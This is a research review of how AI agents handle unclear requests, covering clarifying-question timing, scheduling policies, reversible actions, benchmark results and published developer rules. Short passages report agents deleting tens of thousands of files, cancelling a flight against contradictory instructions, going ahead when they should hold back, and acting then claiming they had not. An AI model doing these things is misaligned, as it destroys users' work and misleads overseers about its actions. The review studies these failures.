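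An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. If it still has prices to compare, it can ask, compare them, and have the answer by the time it finishes. An agent with nothing else to do would only wait after asking, so it may as well search first. In one example, the chance that the person had to answer rose from 50% to 75% when the agent had one more unit of other work. Letting agents withdraw questions can have the same effect, because they can then ask early without giving up the search. A low number of questions is therefore not a reliable sign of a well-designed agent.

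### Why agents can't rank their own questions

Wang and colleagues prove that if each question in the queue gets a score based only on its own task, and the person answers the highest-scoring question first, no such score always gives the best order. In their three-task example, none of the agents has other work, the person is always available, and one search shows whether the fact is in the records.

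| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that the records contain the fact |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

With only A and B in the queue, the person should answer A first, which gives an expected total loss of 6.10 rather than 6.135. When C joins, the person should answer B first, which makes the loss 7.36 rather than 7.65.

Nothing about A or B has changed, but if the person starts with A, both B and C will probably still need answers afterwards. If the person starts with B while A's agent searches, that search has a 75% chance of success, which would leave the person free for C. A score calculated from each task alone can't give the right order in both queues, because it would have to put A above B in one and B above A in the other.

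### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

Finding the best plan for every task together quickly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) solves each task alone and each pair of tasks exactly, and combines the results. Let Vᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task i when it has the person to itself, and Vᵢⱼ the lowest cost of tasks i and j when they share the person. The extra cost of sharing is

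Δᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ

PCP estimates the cost of the whole queue by adding up every Vᵢ and every Δᵢⱼ. In each period it chooses the searches, work and questions that minimize the immediate cost plus the estimated cost of what remains. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for answers, their delays cost 4 and 1 per period, and the person is available half the time. The person should first answer the agent whose delay costs 4. The other agent then waits an extra two periods on average, at a cost of 1 per period, so Δ is 2.

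This estimate is exact when at most two facts are missing. When no search can succeed, PCP's cost is at most twice the optimum. Wang and colleagues compared PCP with simpler policies on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, for which they could calculate the optimal cost.

| Policy | Average cost above the optimum | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| The same method without Δ | 1.24% | 21.0% |
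| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |
| Always ask, in random order | 58.8% | 330.9% |

Most of the benefit comes from planning each agent's searches and questions carefully. Accounting for the fact that the agents share one person saved only another 1.1% on average, but 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks. The version without Δ ignores the delay that each question causes for other agents, so it asks too often.

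PCP also requires estimates of how often the person is available and how likely searches are to succeed. In tests with wrong estimates, its average cost was at most 0.74% above the optimum, but its cost on one set of tasks was 10.3% too high. When the availability estimate was too low, the version without Δ did better.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6.1 Sol agents choose suppliers, with a scripted person answering their questions. The agents made all 640 choices correctly, so the policies differed only in cost. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, PCP saved an average of 11.2% compared with the version without Δ. The savings varied widely across the ten sets of tasks (standard deviation 27.2%), but the average was close to the 9.4% the model had predicted. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, PCP, the version without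 Δ, and the policy that always asks all cost the same because none of them searched.

The agents in this model never act on a guess, so every task waits until a search or an answer supplies the missing fact. Wang and colleagues suggest letting agents guess, at the risk of having to redo work. Guessing would free the person's attention for questions where a mistake would do more harm. If a busy queue raised the penalty for asking from 0.1 to 0.3, the agent deciding between drafting and sending should draft without asking, because the answer is worth only 0.16. The agent deciding between archiving and sending should still ask, unless the user could easily correct a mistake afterwards.

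## Acting while the goal is still uncertain

An agent has to act with several candidate goals still open when it decides that a question isn't worth the interruption, or asks one and gets no reply. For "take care of this email", it could pursue the likeliest goal, or choose the action with the best average or worst-case result across those goals. It could start with steps that every goal needs, or keep to steps the user can undo. It could also state its assumption, or offer several readings and let the user choose. An agent can combine most of these policies, but each fails on some requests.

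### Choosing one action

Suppose the user archives most messages like this one, so the agent gives archiving a weight of 0.45, drafting a reply 0.35, summarizing 0.15 and sending a reply 0.05. The values in the table are illustrative, with the right result worth 1 and doing nothing worth 0. An unwanted draft is a small nuisance, while an unwanted reply to a client does serious harm.

| Action | Archive wanted | Draft wanted | Summary wanted | Reply wanted | Average | Worst case |
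|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.025 | −1 |
| Draft | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.32 | −0.1 |
| Summarize | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0 |
| Send | −5 | −5 | −5 | 1 | −4.7 | −5 |

An agent that pursues the likeliest goal archives the message. It will be wrong 55% of the time, and on average it does slightly worse than an agent that does nothing. This policy is reasonable when one reading is much likelier than the others or when mistakes hardly matter. If the other three goals keep their relative probabilities, archiving becomes better than drafting once the probability that the user wants the message archived passes about 58%.

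An agent that maximizes average value would draft a reply. CLIPS used the same rule, but minimized average cost instead, when it opened the door that led to both gems. The result depends on estimated values. If the agent reports that it archived the message and the user can restore it with one click, wrongly archiving it might be worth only −0.1, whatever the user wanted instead. The average for archiving would then be 0.395, which is higher than the average for drafting. A designer may therefore gain more from making mistakes visible and easy to fix than from refining the weights.

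An agent that looks only at worst cases would summarize the message or do nothing, since neither can end below 0. This rule needs no probabilities, which is an advantage when a language model's confidence scores are unreliable. But it gives a one-in-a-thousand reading as much influence as the most likely one. It also pushes the agent towards inaction. If an unwanted summary wasted even a few seconds of the user's time, the agent would do nothing. Yet doing nothing could also end below 0 if the client needs an answer by five o'clock.

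### Steps that every goal needs

Some early steps are useful whatever the user meant. All four email plans begin by finding the message. Let V_g(s) be the cost of the cheapest plan from state s to goal g, and let Q_g(s, a) be the cost of the cheapest plan that begins with action a. An action is a shared first step if

Q_g(s, a) = V_g(s) for every candidate goal g

so that taking it makes no plan more expensive. Finding the message passes this test. Reading it does not quite pass, because an agent can archive a message without reading it. A designer can allow a small extra cost and let the agent read anyway.

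Reading the message is worth the extra step because it also gives the agent evidence about the user's goal. If the message is a newsletter, the user is much more likely to want it archived, and if it asks when the user is free, they are much more likely to want a reply. Reading may settle the goal without interrupting the user or changing the mailbox. Drafting a reply serves fewer of the possible goals, but it completes one of them and most of another.

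The policy gives the agent little to do when the plans diverge early. "Handle my appointment" could mean moving the event or deleting it. Both plans start by finding the event, but they share no steps after that.

A step shared by every candidate plan can still do harm. Suppose a user writes "sort out the overdue invoice", and the agent considers two goals, demanding payment and offering more time. Both plans might begin with a message to the client confirming the amount. If the user meant to write off the debt quietly, the agent will have reminded the client of it. The agent can't be sure a shared step is safe unless its list includes the goal the user meant, so it makes sense to hold shared steps that reach other people to the same standard as any other message.

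### Steps the user can undo

In planning terms, an action is reversible if some plan leads from the new state back to the old one. Archiving an email in Gmail is reversible because an agent can put the INBOX label back. Sending an email can't be reversed, except during the few seconds that some mail services hold a message before it leaves.

This test covers only the facts that the designer's vocabulary can express. Suppose an agent moves a shared meeting to Friday and then moves it back to Thursday. The calendar is as it was, but everyone invited has received two notices, and someone may have given the Thursday slot to another meeting in between. Similarly, a draft saved in a personal mailbox is private, but a colleague might read or send one saved in a shared mailbox. One remedy is to add a fact such as `(seen-by ?m ?p)`, meaning that person p has seen item m, and to define no action that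 removes it. A planner would then find no plan that fully undoes a step other people can see.

The user also has to notice a step in time to undo it, as in the earlier choice between archiving first and asking first. One change to a folder is easy to reverse, but sorting out 300 reversible changes takes a day unless the agent kept a list of them.

An agent can often replace a step that can't be undone with one that can. It can write a draft instead of sending a message, move a file to the trash instead of deleting it, or edit a copy instead of the original. Sometimes the substitute doesn't achieve what the user wanted. Moving files to the trash doesn't free up storage if the service counts trash towards the storage limit. If the user wanted to cancel dinner before the guest left home, a draft cancellation is no use if the user finds it after the guest has left.

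### Stating the assumption

The agent can act on one interpretation of the request and tell the user which one it chose, for example "I drafted a reply to this and left the message in your inbox." The user can read this note in a few seconds and object before the draft is sent.

Such a note helps only if it mentions the assumption that matters. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent the price of aquarium tickets for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine. The agent finds a price that matches the website. The teacher checks the agent's steps and approves the purchase, but has to pay a surcharge on arrival because the agent assumed that all the children lived in the state. The teacher had mentioned ages because youth tickets are usually cheaper, but hadn't thought of residency.

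Several systems already display an agent's assumptions so that users can correct them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues object that users still have to notice the conflict and know the alternatives. The teacher could easily skim past "I assumed state residents", while "This price is for state residents, and others pay more" shows why the assumption matters. The agent has to show either note before the purchase, because afterwards it would only explain the surcharge.

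### Returning several readings

When the output is an answer or a piece of code, the agent can write one version for each interpretation of the request and let the user pick. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small language model to do this. In one of their examples, a film database receives the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so the model returns two database queries, each with a sentence stating the interpretation it uses.

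Their training method, IntentRL, needs only a set of correct answers for each request, so nobody has to write out the readings. It uses one reward for ambiguous requests and another for clear ones:

- ambiguous: correct answers found / all correct answers (recall)
- clear: correct answers found / answers given (precision)

If the model gives three answers to the film request, including both correct ones, it receives the full reward of 1, with no penalty for the extra answer. If it gives three answers to a clear request and one is right, it receives 1/3. Scoring clear requests this way is meant to stop the model from inventing ambiguity.

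Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, and compared it with an identical model trained to imitate example answers. They also instructed models they had not trained to look for multiple readings. The training data was Ambrosia, a collection of database requests. AmbiQT is a separate collection with more complicated databases, which the trained models had not seen.

| Method | All readings found, Ambrosia | Precision on clear requests, Ambrosia | All readings found, AmbiQT |
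|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only, 4B | 3.8% | 18.8% | 9.3% |
| Instructions only, 235B | 18.3% | 57.8% | 38.2% |
| Trained on examples, 4B | 58.8% | 74.7% | 9.1% |
| IntentRL, 4B | 74.1% | 74.7% | 49.1% |

As the last column shows, training the model to imitate examples helped little on new databases, while the IntentRL model found every reading for almost half of the requests on those databases. It also beat a model nearly sixty times its size that had only received instructions. Saparina and Lapata found that repeatedly sampling the untrained model didn't recover the different readings, so an agent can't count on finding ambiguity by running the same request several times.

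IntentRL did less well at recognizing clear requests in conversation. On questions about a passage of text, it found all the correct answers for 61.0% of the ambiguous ones, but its precision on clear questions was only 40.7%, meaning that more than half of its answers to them were superfluous or wrong. The reward probably contributed, because it did not penalize extra answers to ambiguous requests, which made up three quarters of the training data. The method also scored these answers by word overlap, which is a looser test than running a database query.

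Saparina and Lapata consider it safer to present too many interpretations than to silently commit to one. That may be right for a single high-stakes question. But someone who gives an agent 30 small tasks a day would find a menu after every clear request tiresome, and might soon pick the first item without reading the rest.

The stated readings mostly described the answers accurately. Three annotators reviewed 172 pairs of readings and answers, and about nine times in ten they said the reading explained its answer. But the model sometimes described one reading correctly and then wrote a query that didn't follow it, which would mislead a user. ClarifySTL similarly translated an approved sentence into the wrong formula.

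Database queries like these only look things up, so running both does no damage. An email agent can't carry out conflicting readings, but it can prepare the results without applying them, by showing the summary and the draft side by side and offering to archive the message. This works when there are only a few readings. Saparina and Lapata set a limit of five and suggest that clarifying questions may suit requests with more.

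### Showing the paths an agent didn't take

In longer tasks, the agent makes too many small choices to cover in a single sentence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose Agentic Path Maps, displays that show the user, after the agent has finished, what other choices it could have made and where they would have led. To find out how such a display might work, they narrowed 2,402 papers in fields such as decision trees and the explanation of AI decisions to 56 that showed users several alternatives. From these they drew eight design decisions, including how many alternatives to show, whether the user or the agent selects them, and how the user can explore them.

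They then ran a test of the number of alternatives with 48 people who knew some statistics. Each person considered whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs and whether size helps capuchin monkeys win fights. Expert analysts had worked out nine defensible ways to analyse the data for each question. A data analysis agent had carried out these analyses, and the results ranged from positive to negative.

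For one question, the participant saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result. For the other, they saw three or nine analyses in a grid, with a column for each analysis and a row for each choice, such as which statistical model to use. Participants gave their best estimate before and after. The researchers measured how far the display moved them:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate)

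Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 7 gives that result a weight of 0.7. When people saw several analyses, they gave an extreme result about 0.28 less weight, a very large effect by the researchers' standard. Their final estimates were also closer to the middle of the nine results, although that effect was less certain.

People spent more than two minutes longer on the grid and reported more mental effort, but about two thirds still preferred it. Seeing nine analyses may have reduced reliance on extreme results slightly more than seeing three, but the evidence was too uncertain to confirm a difference, and people who saw three reported somewhat more productive thinking. Showing a few well-chosen alternatives seems like a sensible default.

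The most important finding for agent design is that only six of the 48 participants named a specific variable or model to change when the researchers asked what they would try next. If an interface lists only what the agent did, users have to think of the alternatives themselves, which few people do.

The study supports a narrower claim than the aquarium example suggests. Participants had no private intention for the agent to miss, so the experiment measured how strongly people cling to one result, not whether they can find the result they wanted. The comparison condition also showed only the most extreme analysis, which made the display look as useful as possible. The alternatives came from human experts, and an agent that generates its own could leave out the one that matters, as the ticket agent might have left out residency.

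### The developers' written rules

Companies that train models also publish rules for situations like these. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Anthropic's counterpart is the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026.

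In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new Model Spec with the previous one. By his account, OpenAI wants GPT to follow both the letter and the spirit of a request, and to satisfy every reading of an ambiguous one if it can. GPT should check with users who might not endorse a request on reflection, and otherwise ask for clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. But it should not treat its forecast of what they will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made". In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret an angry email, and GPT can raise that possibility but should leave the decision to the user.

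Anthropic asks Claude to look for the most plausible reading of a request, interpreting it neither too literally nor too liberally. Waiting for a person during a long task wastes time, so Anthropic wants Claude to find a way to ask its question, keep working in the meantime, and make its choices clear and reversible. Claude should be especially cautious before destructive actions, because pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then.

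Suppose a user forwards a complaint from a client, writes "take care of this email", and boards a plane. The last column gives a likely result of applying the rules.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | For the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated wishes | Follow the spirit as well as the letter | Respect the standards the user takes for granted | A courteous reply, though the user didn't mention tone |
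| Several readings | Serve all of them if possible | Find the most plausible one, and ask if the ambiguity is real | OpenAI's rule favours a summary and a draft; Anthropic's might produce only the draft |
| Assumptions | Don't replace the user's decision with a prediction | Make choices clear | A note that the reply is unsent and why |
| Steps that can't be taken back | Raise possible regrets and control side effects | Pause for confirmation before destructive steps | The reply waits for the user |

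The two sets of rules lead to nearly the same behaviour here, although Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The complaint is also an easy case, because writing a draft has almost no downside. Mowshowitz similarly criticises many of the new examples in the Model Spec for having answers so obvious that they teach little about hard cases. If the client will cancel the contract unless a reply arrives before the plane lands, leaving the draft unsent may do more damage than sending a cautious holding reply. General instructions to be careful don't settle which to choose, so the agent must still weigh probabilities against harm.

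OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling and reporting side effects from root level to user level, so users can now override it. A user who wants fast, uninterrupted work can therefore tell GPT to be less careful about side effects. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. GPT must also treat side effects as real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test.

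A model's behaviour can also differ from its written rules. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

### When an agent deletes files

The previous Model Spec separated misaligned goals from execution errors, in which the assistant understands the task but carries it out badly. The two can look the same afterwards. In an example from OpenAI (2025), a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI classed this as a misaligned goal because the assistant had misunderstood the task. The new version puts both under failures that originate with GPT. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, which seems right for anyone trying to learn from an accident, because the remedies differ.

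According to 2026 reports, Claude deleted about 48,000 project files and, in another case, a law professor's notes. Such cases need to be sorted by cause. If the user asked the agent to delete unneeded files and it included current work, the goal was unclear, and asking what "unneeded" covered could have prevented the loss. If the user named one folder and a mistyped path made the command delete another, the request was clear, and the agent needed to check its command, not ask what the user meant. If the user had forbidden any deletion and the agent went ahead anyway, it disobeyed a clear limit.

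Distinguishing these cases requires the exact wording of the request, any limits the user had set, and the log of commands. The size of the loss doesn't help. Without those records, neither report is evidence that agents misread vague requests, and neither should be counted as a case where an agent acted on the wrong goal.

Two of the policies above would reduce the damage from any of the three mistakes. If the agent's tools can only move files to the trash, the user can get them back. And if the harness, rather than the model, lists the affected files and waits for approval, a user who expected to lose a few dozen will notice a list of 48,000.

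## How current agents handle unclear requests

When a request is unclear, agents built on the models of 2025 and 2026 often go ahead and get the task wrong. Letting them ask questions helps, but they seldom do as well as they do with complete instructions. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers take a task an agent can do, remove some of the information or make it vague, and have a language model play the user.

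### Deleting facts from tasks that agents can do

Pu and colleagues, who proposed the four kinds of missing information, took their tasks from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests whether agents can choose and use the right tools, TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro consists of repairs to real programs. They made the requests unclear in three steps.

1. A language model splits the instructions into separate facts. It scores each one for how critical it is and how easily an agent could guess it, and ranks the facts by criticality × (1 − guessability).
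2. The program deletes one or two high-ranking facts.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. If they always fail, the deletion is *outcome-critical*. If they sometimes succeed but their attempts end in different states, it is *divergent*. If every attempt reaches the same successful result, it is *benign*, because the agents could infer the missing fact.

Sometimes every attempt fails in the same way because the deletion created a different but valid task. The researchers use a language model to look for these cases so they can discard them. Of 233 shortened versions of tasks from TheAgentCompany, 146 were critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign, and 18 were new tasks.

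The final collection has 285 shortened tasks. Agents attempted each task three times with a tool for asking questions and three times without it. The simulated user knew the original instructions but answered only questions about the deleted facts. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | MCP-Atlas, complete instructions | Facts missing, cannot ask | Facts missing, can ask | Attempts with a question | SWE-Bench Pro, cannot ask | SWE-Bench Pro, can ask | Attempts with a question |
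|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97% | 69 | 91 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 46 | 72 | 63% | 69 | 73 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73% | 79 | 79 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50% | 73 | 72 | 0% |

The fall from 100% to 47% for Opus 4.5 is largely due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had each completed at least once, so the starting figure for those three models is 100% by design. They also picked half of the shortened versions because agents had always failed them, so a result near 50% is unsurprising. The recovery to 78% is more informative, because the simulated user could supply every deleted fact and Opus 4.5 still failed 22 of the 100 tasks.

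How often a model asks for clarification depends on what it is told about the user. When Sonnet 4.5 was told that the user was in a live session and that it should not guess, it asked 266 questions in 300 attempts. When it was told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124. Those 124 questions improved partial progress about two thirds as much as the 266 did.

A language model that reviewed the questions found faults in most of them, usually because the agent had combined several questions into one. It flagged poor question quality in 97% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked something, and in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Some users may prefer one long message to several interruptions, so not all of these are real faults.

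These results come from deleting facts. In a smaller test, agents sometimes did worse when a fact was replaced with a vague phrase than when it was deleted. They often guessed confidently and wrongly at the meaning of a phrase such as "the file", whereas a visible gap may prompt them to ask. Pu and colleagues also left out requests with several valid readings, so the 78% figure doesn't cover requests such as "take care of this email".

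### When the missing fact arrives

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether a missing fact helps less the later it arrives. They took 84 of the shortened tasks, removed the tool for asking questions, and supplied the deleted fact in a user message partway through. They timed the message as a percentage of the number of actions the same model needed with complete instructions. The table again gives the percentage of tasks completed at least once in three attempts.

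| Missing fact | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Constraint, MCP-Atlas | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
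| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, giving the agent a fact about the goal 10% of the way through the work raised success by 38 points. Giving it at 30% raised success by 10 points, about a quarter as much, and the benefit disappeared only at 70%. This decline is slower than the one described in the paper's abstract, where such facts lose nearly all their value after 10% of the work. These results come from 18 combinations of model and task, so the 10-point benefit amounts to about two successes.

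MCP-Atlas tasks are also short, at 6 to 20 actions, so the message marked 10% arrives at the first or second action and the one marked 30% arrives by the sixth. By then, an agent that started with the wrong tools has already taken many of the task's actions.

On SWE-Bench Pro, facts about the goal kept most of their value even when they arrived late, adding 40 points at 10%, 35 at 30% and 25 at 90%. Some of these tasks took only one action when the instructions were complete, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes the decline look smaller than it is. On TheAgentCompany, these facts made no visible difference at any point, but agents succeeded on only 20% of the goal tasks even with complete instructions.

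The abstract also contrasts goals with inputs, such as which file to use, and reports that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through the task. On MCP-Atlas, however, an input fact added 13 points when supplied 10% of the way through and 3 points at 30%. Inputs thus kept about a quarter of their early benefit, as goals did. On SWE-Bench Pro, inputs lost value faster than goals. These figures don't support a general rule that questions about inputs can wait longer.

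MCP-Atlas provides no useful evidence about constraints, because agents did equally badly with and without them. This is probably due to the sample. In Pu and colleagues' larger set from the same benchmark, Opus 4.5's success on tasks with missing constraints rose from 37% to 78% when it could ask questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, a constraint added 25 points at 10% and 12 at 90%.

Another claim in the abstract is that giving an agent any fact after the halfway point is worse than never giving it. This was true of facts about inputs on MCP-Atlas, where agents succeeded 25% of the time when they got the fact 90% of the way through the task, and 33% of the time without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, every kind of fact still helped at the 90% point. Asking early is still good advice, because early facts usually helped more and late ones left more work to redo.

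Gulati and colleagues then ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In Pu and colleagues' experiment on the same benchmark, the same three models had asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of attempts. The tasks and set-up differed somewhat, so how often a model asks depends partly on the experiment.

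### Finding out which task the user means

A failed task doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the request or understood it and did the work badly. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, separate the two by stopping before the agent begins the work. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) models decisions in which the agent sees only part of the situation. Here the agent sees only the conversation, not the task the user wants or how much of it the user has worked out so far.

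A simulated user might open with "I need something to keep him busy" when the intended task is to buy a particular toy excavator. The agent can ask questions for up to 15 turns or declare that it is ready to start. After each exchange, a separate language model makes the user's idea of the task more definite. The researchers have the agent rank 15 candidate tasks in a side conversation that doesn't affect the main one. The agent succeeds if it ranks the intended task first when it declares that it is ready. Random guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time.

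Dai and colleagues tested 14 models on shopping, professional assignments and command-line work. The table shows how often selected models recovered the task from the vaguest requests.

| Model | Shopping | Professional work | Command-line work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.9% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.6% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.9% | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 23.9% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
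| Qwen3.5-35B | 53.9% | 27.4% | 29.3% |
| Average of all 14 | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |

GPT-5.4 committed after one or two turns in all three settings, so it learned almost nothing from the conversation. Asking more was not enough by itself, since the small model Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns but recovered only 16% of the shopping tasks.

The scores in Dai and colleagues' abstract, 22% to 32% for models and 48% for people, come from different tests. The people worked only on shopping, with clearer opening requests, in 50 sessions covering five products. On those products, the median model scored about 25% and the best, GLM-5.1, scored 36.9%. The standard errors were 7.1 points for people and 6.0 for GLM-5.1, so people's lead over GLM-5.1 could be chance. Difficulty also varied widely between products. Half of the models found the right dog treats every time, but only one ever found the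 right travel mug.

In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the models transcripts of conversations that people had conducted and asked the models to pick the product. The median model's success rate rose to 49.5%, about the same as the people's. The models could interpret good answers but lacked the skill to ask questions that produced them.

All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the figures probably understate what they can do. But more reasoning might not close the gap, since it did not help GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask in the REVOIR experiments.

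### Asking about the right thing and still answering wrongly

"What was Meta Platforms' operating income?" has at least two correct answers for 2023. The whole company earned \$46.75 billion, and the segment that contains its social apps earned \$62.87 billion. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) collects 173 such questions from company filings in English and Chinese. An agent can search the filings, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, and answer.

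GPT-5 asked at least one clarifying question in 99% of cases, and its questions usually concerned the right kind of ambiguity. But it gave the intended answer only 20.2% of the time, compared with 95.4% when the researchers told it which reading the user had in mind. Requiring four rounds of clarifying questions lowered its score to 1.5%. The best model tested on all 173 test questions, Qwen3.5-35B, scored 28.9%.

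Wang, Kwok and colleagues conclude that agents fail to use what they learn in their answers. The yes-or-no format of the agents' questions could also explain the failure. Based on the researchers' count of plausible readings, the average request carried 2.2 bits of uncertainty, so an agent would need more than two replies on average, even if it chose its questions perfectly. For example, an agent may rightly ask whether the user means the whole company, hear "no", and still not know which of several segments the user means.

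The way the researchers selected questions also lowered scores. They had a model try each question ten times without clarification and discarded the question if two or more attempts gave the intended answer and reading. This removed questions whose intended meaning was the obvious one. People scored only 30% on a sample of 50 questions, so part of the difficulty comes from the test itself.

### Too few questions and too many

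An agent that always asks for clarification would do well on a test made up only of unclear requests. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks that differ in a single detail. The agent should do the work in one version and refuse or ask in the other. It gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always stops scores zero.

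Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models overall, handling 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. Only two of the eight kinds of trigger concern unclear requests. When an instruction left out a detail, Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 69.4% of the pairs. When an instruction had more than one reading, it handled 33.3%, and GLM-5 did best with 53.3%. Each kind has only 30 to 39 pairs, and each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little.

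Across all eight kinds, models went ahead in 80.6% of the tasks they should have done and correctly held back in 59.1% of the tasks that called for restraint. In about a fifth of the tasks that called for restraint, they went ahead anyway. In another 17.8%, they didn't take the critical action but didn't tell the user why. In 2.6%, they acted and then said they had not. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

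A model may recognize that a request is ambiguous and still not ask about it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave models ambiguous questions to answer as they ordinarily would, and also asked them directly whether questions were ambiguous. The models could often recognize ambiguity but rarely asked a clarifying question.

Telling a model to ask more questions causes other problems. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested GPT-5.4 on general-knowledge questions, database requests and requests for charts. In a request for senior employees, for example, "senior" could refer to age, rank or joining date. If the model answered based on the wrong interpretation, a simulated user corrected it and the conversation continued. The table shows the average number of faults per conversation on the general-knowledge questions. Irrelevant questions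 count for less if the model asked them early in the conversation.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4 | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None about ambiguity | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| A tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask prevented about two thirds of its wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversation. The model used some of the extra questions to confirm things it had already inferred correctly, and others to split a settled point into finer ones. The same happened with the database requests. For charts, the instruction increased the share of conversations without a fault from 19.9% to 29.6%, perhaps because a chart has only a few things to settle.

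The tuned prompt did best on all three collections, but more than half of the conversations still had a fault. Dutta and colleagues developed it from 600 conversations on the same three collections, so its advantage may be smaller on other tasks. They also counted a question as irrelevant if it was not about one of the user's listed preferences, though a real user might have welcomed some of those questions.

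### Newer models

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two GPT-5.6 models, two versions of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3, each in four harnesses. It has seven versions of each of its 48 tasks, one complete and six with an ambiguous or missing goal, context or constraint. "Context" includes the inputs that Pu and colleagues count separately. An agent succeeds only if it finishes the original task and obeys all of its rules.

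| Version of the task | Finished | Succeeded | Estimated success if users had replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

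The success figures underrate agents that ask questions. Nobody answered the questions, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask what the user wanted was counted as having failed. The last column corrects for this by giving each run that contained a question the same agent's average result on the complete task. Even with this correction, the success rate with a missing goal is less than half the 76.5% that agents achieved with complete instructions, because most runs contained no question.

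The zero for missing constraints also needs careful interpretation, because the evaluators enforced rules that the request no longer mentioned. An agent could succeed only by obeying a rule it had not seen. A cautious agent might have asked before taking the forbidden actions that involved protected information, but other forbidden actions would have looked like ordinary work.

The harness had more influence than the model on how often agents asked clarifying questions. In NullClaw, the five models asked in 26.6% of the unclear runs on average, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. The two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions but worst when information was missing, even with credit for the questions they asked.

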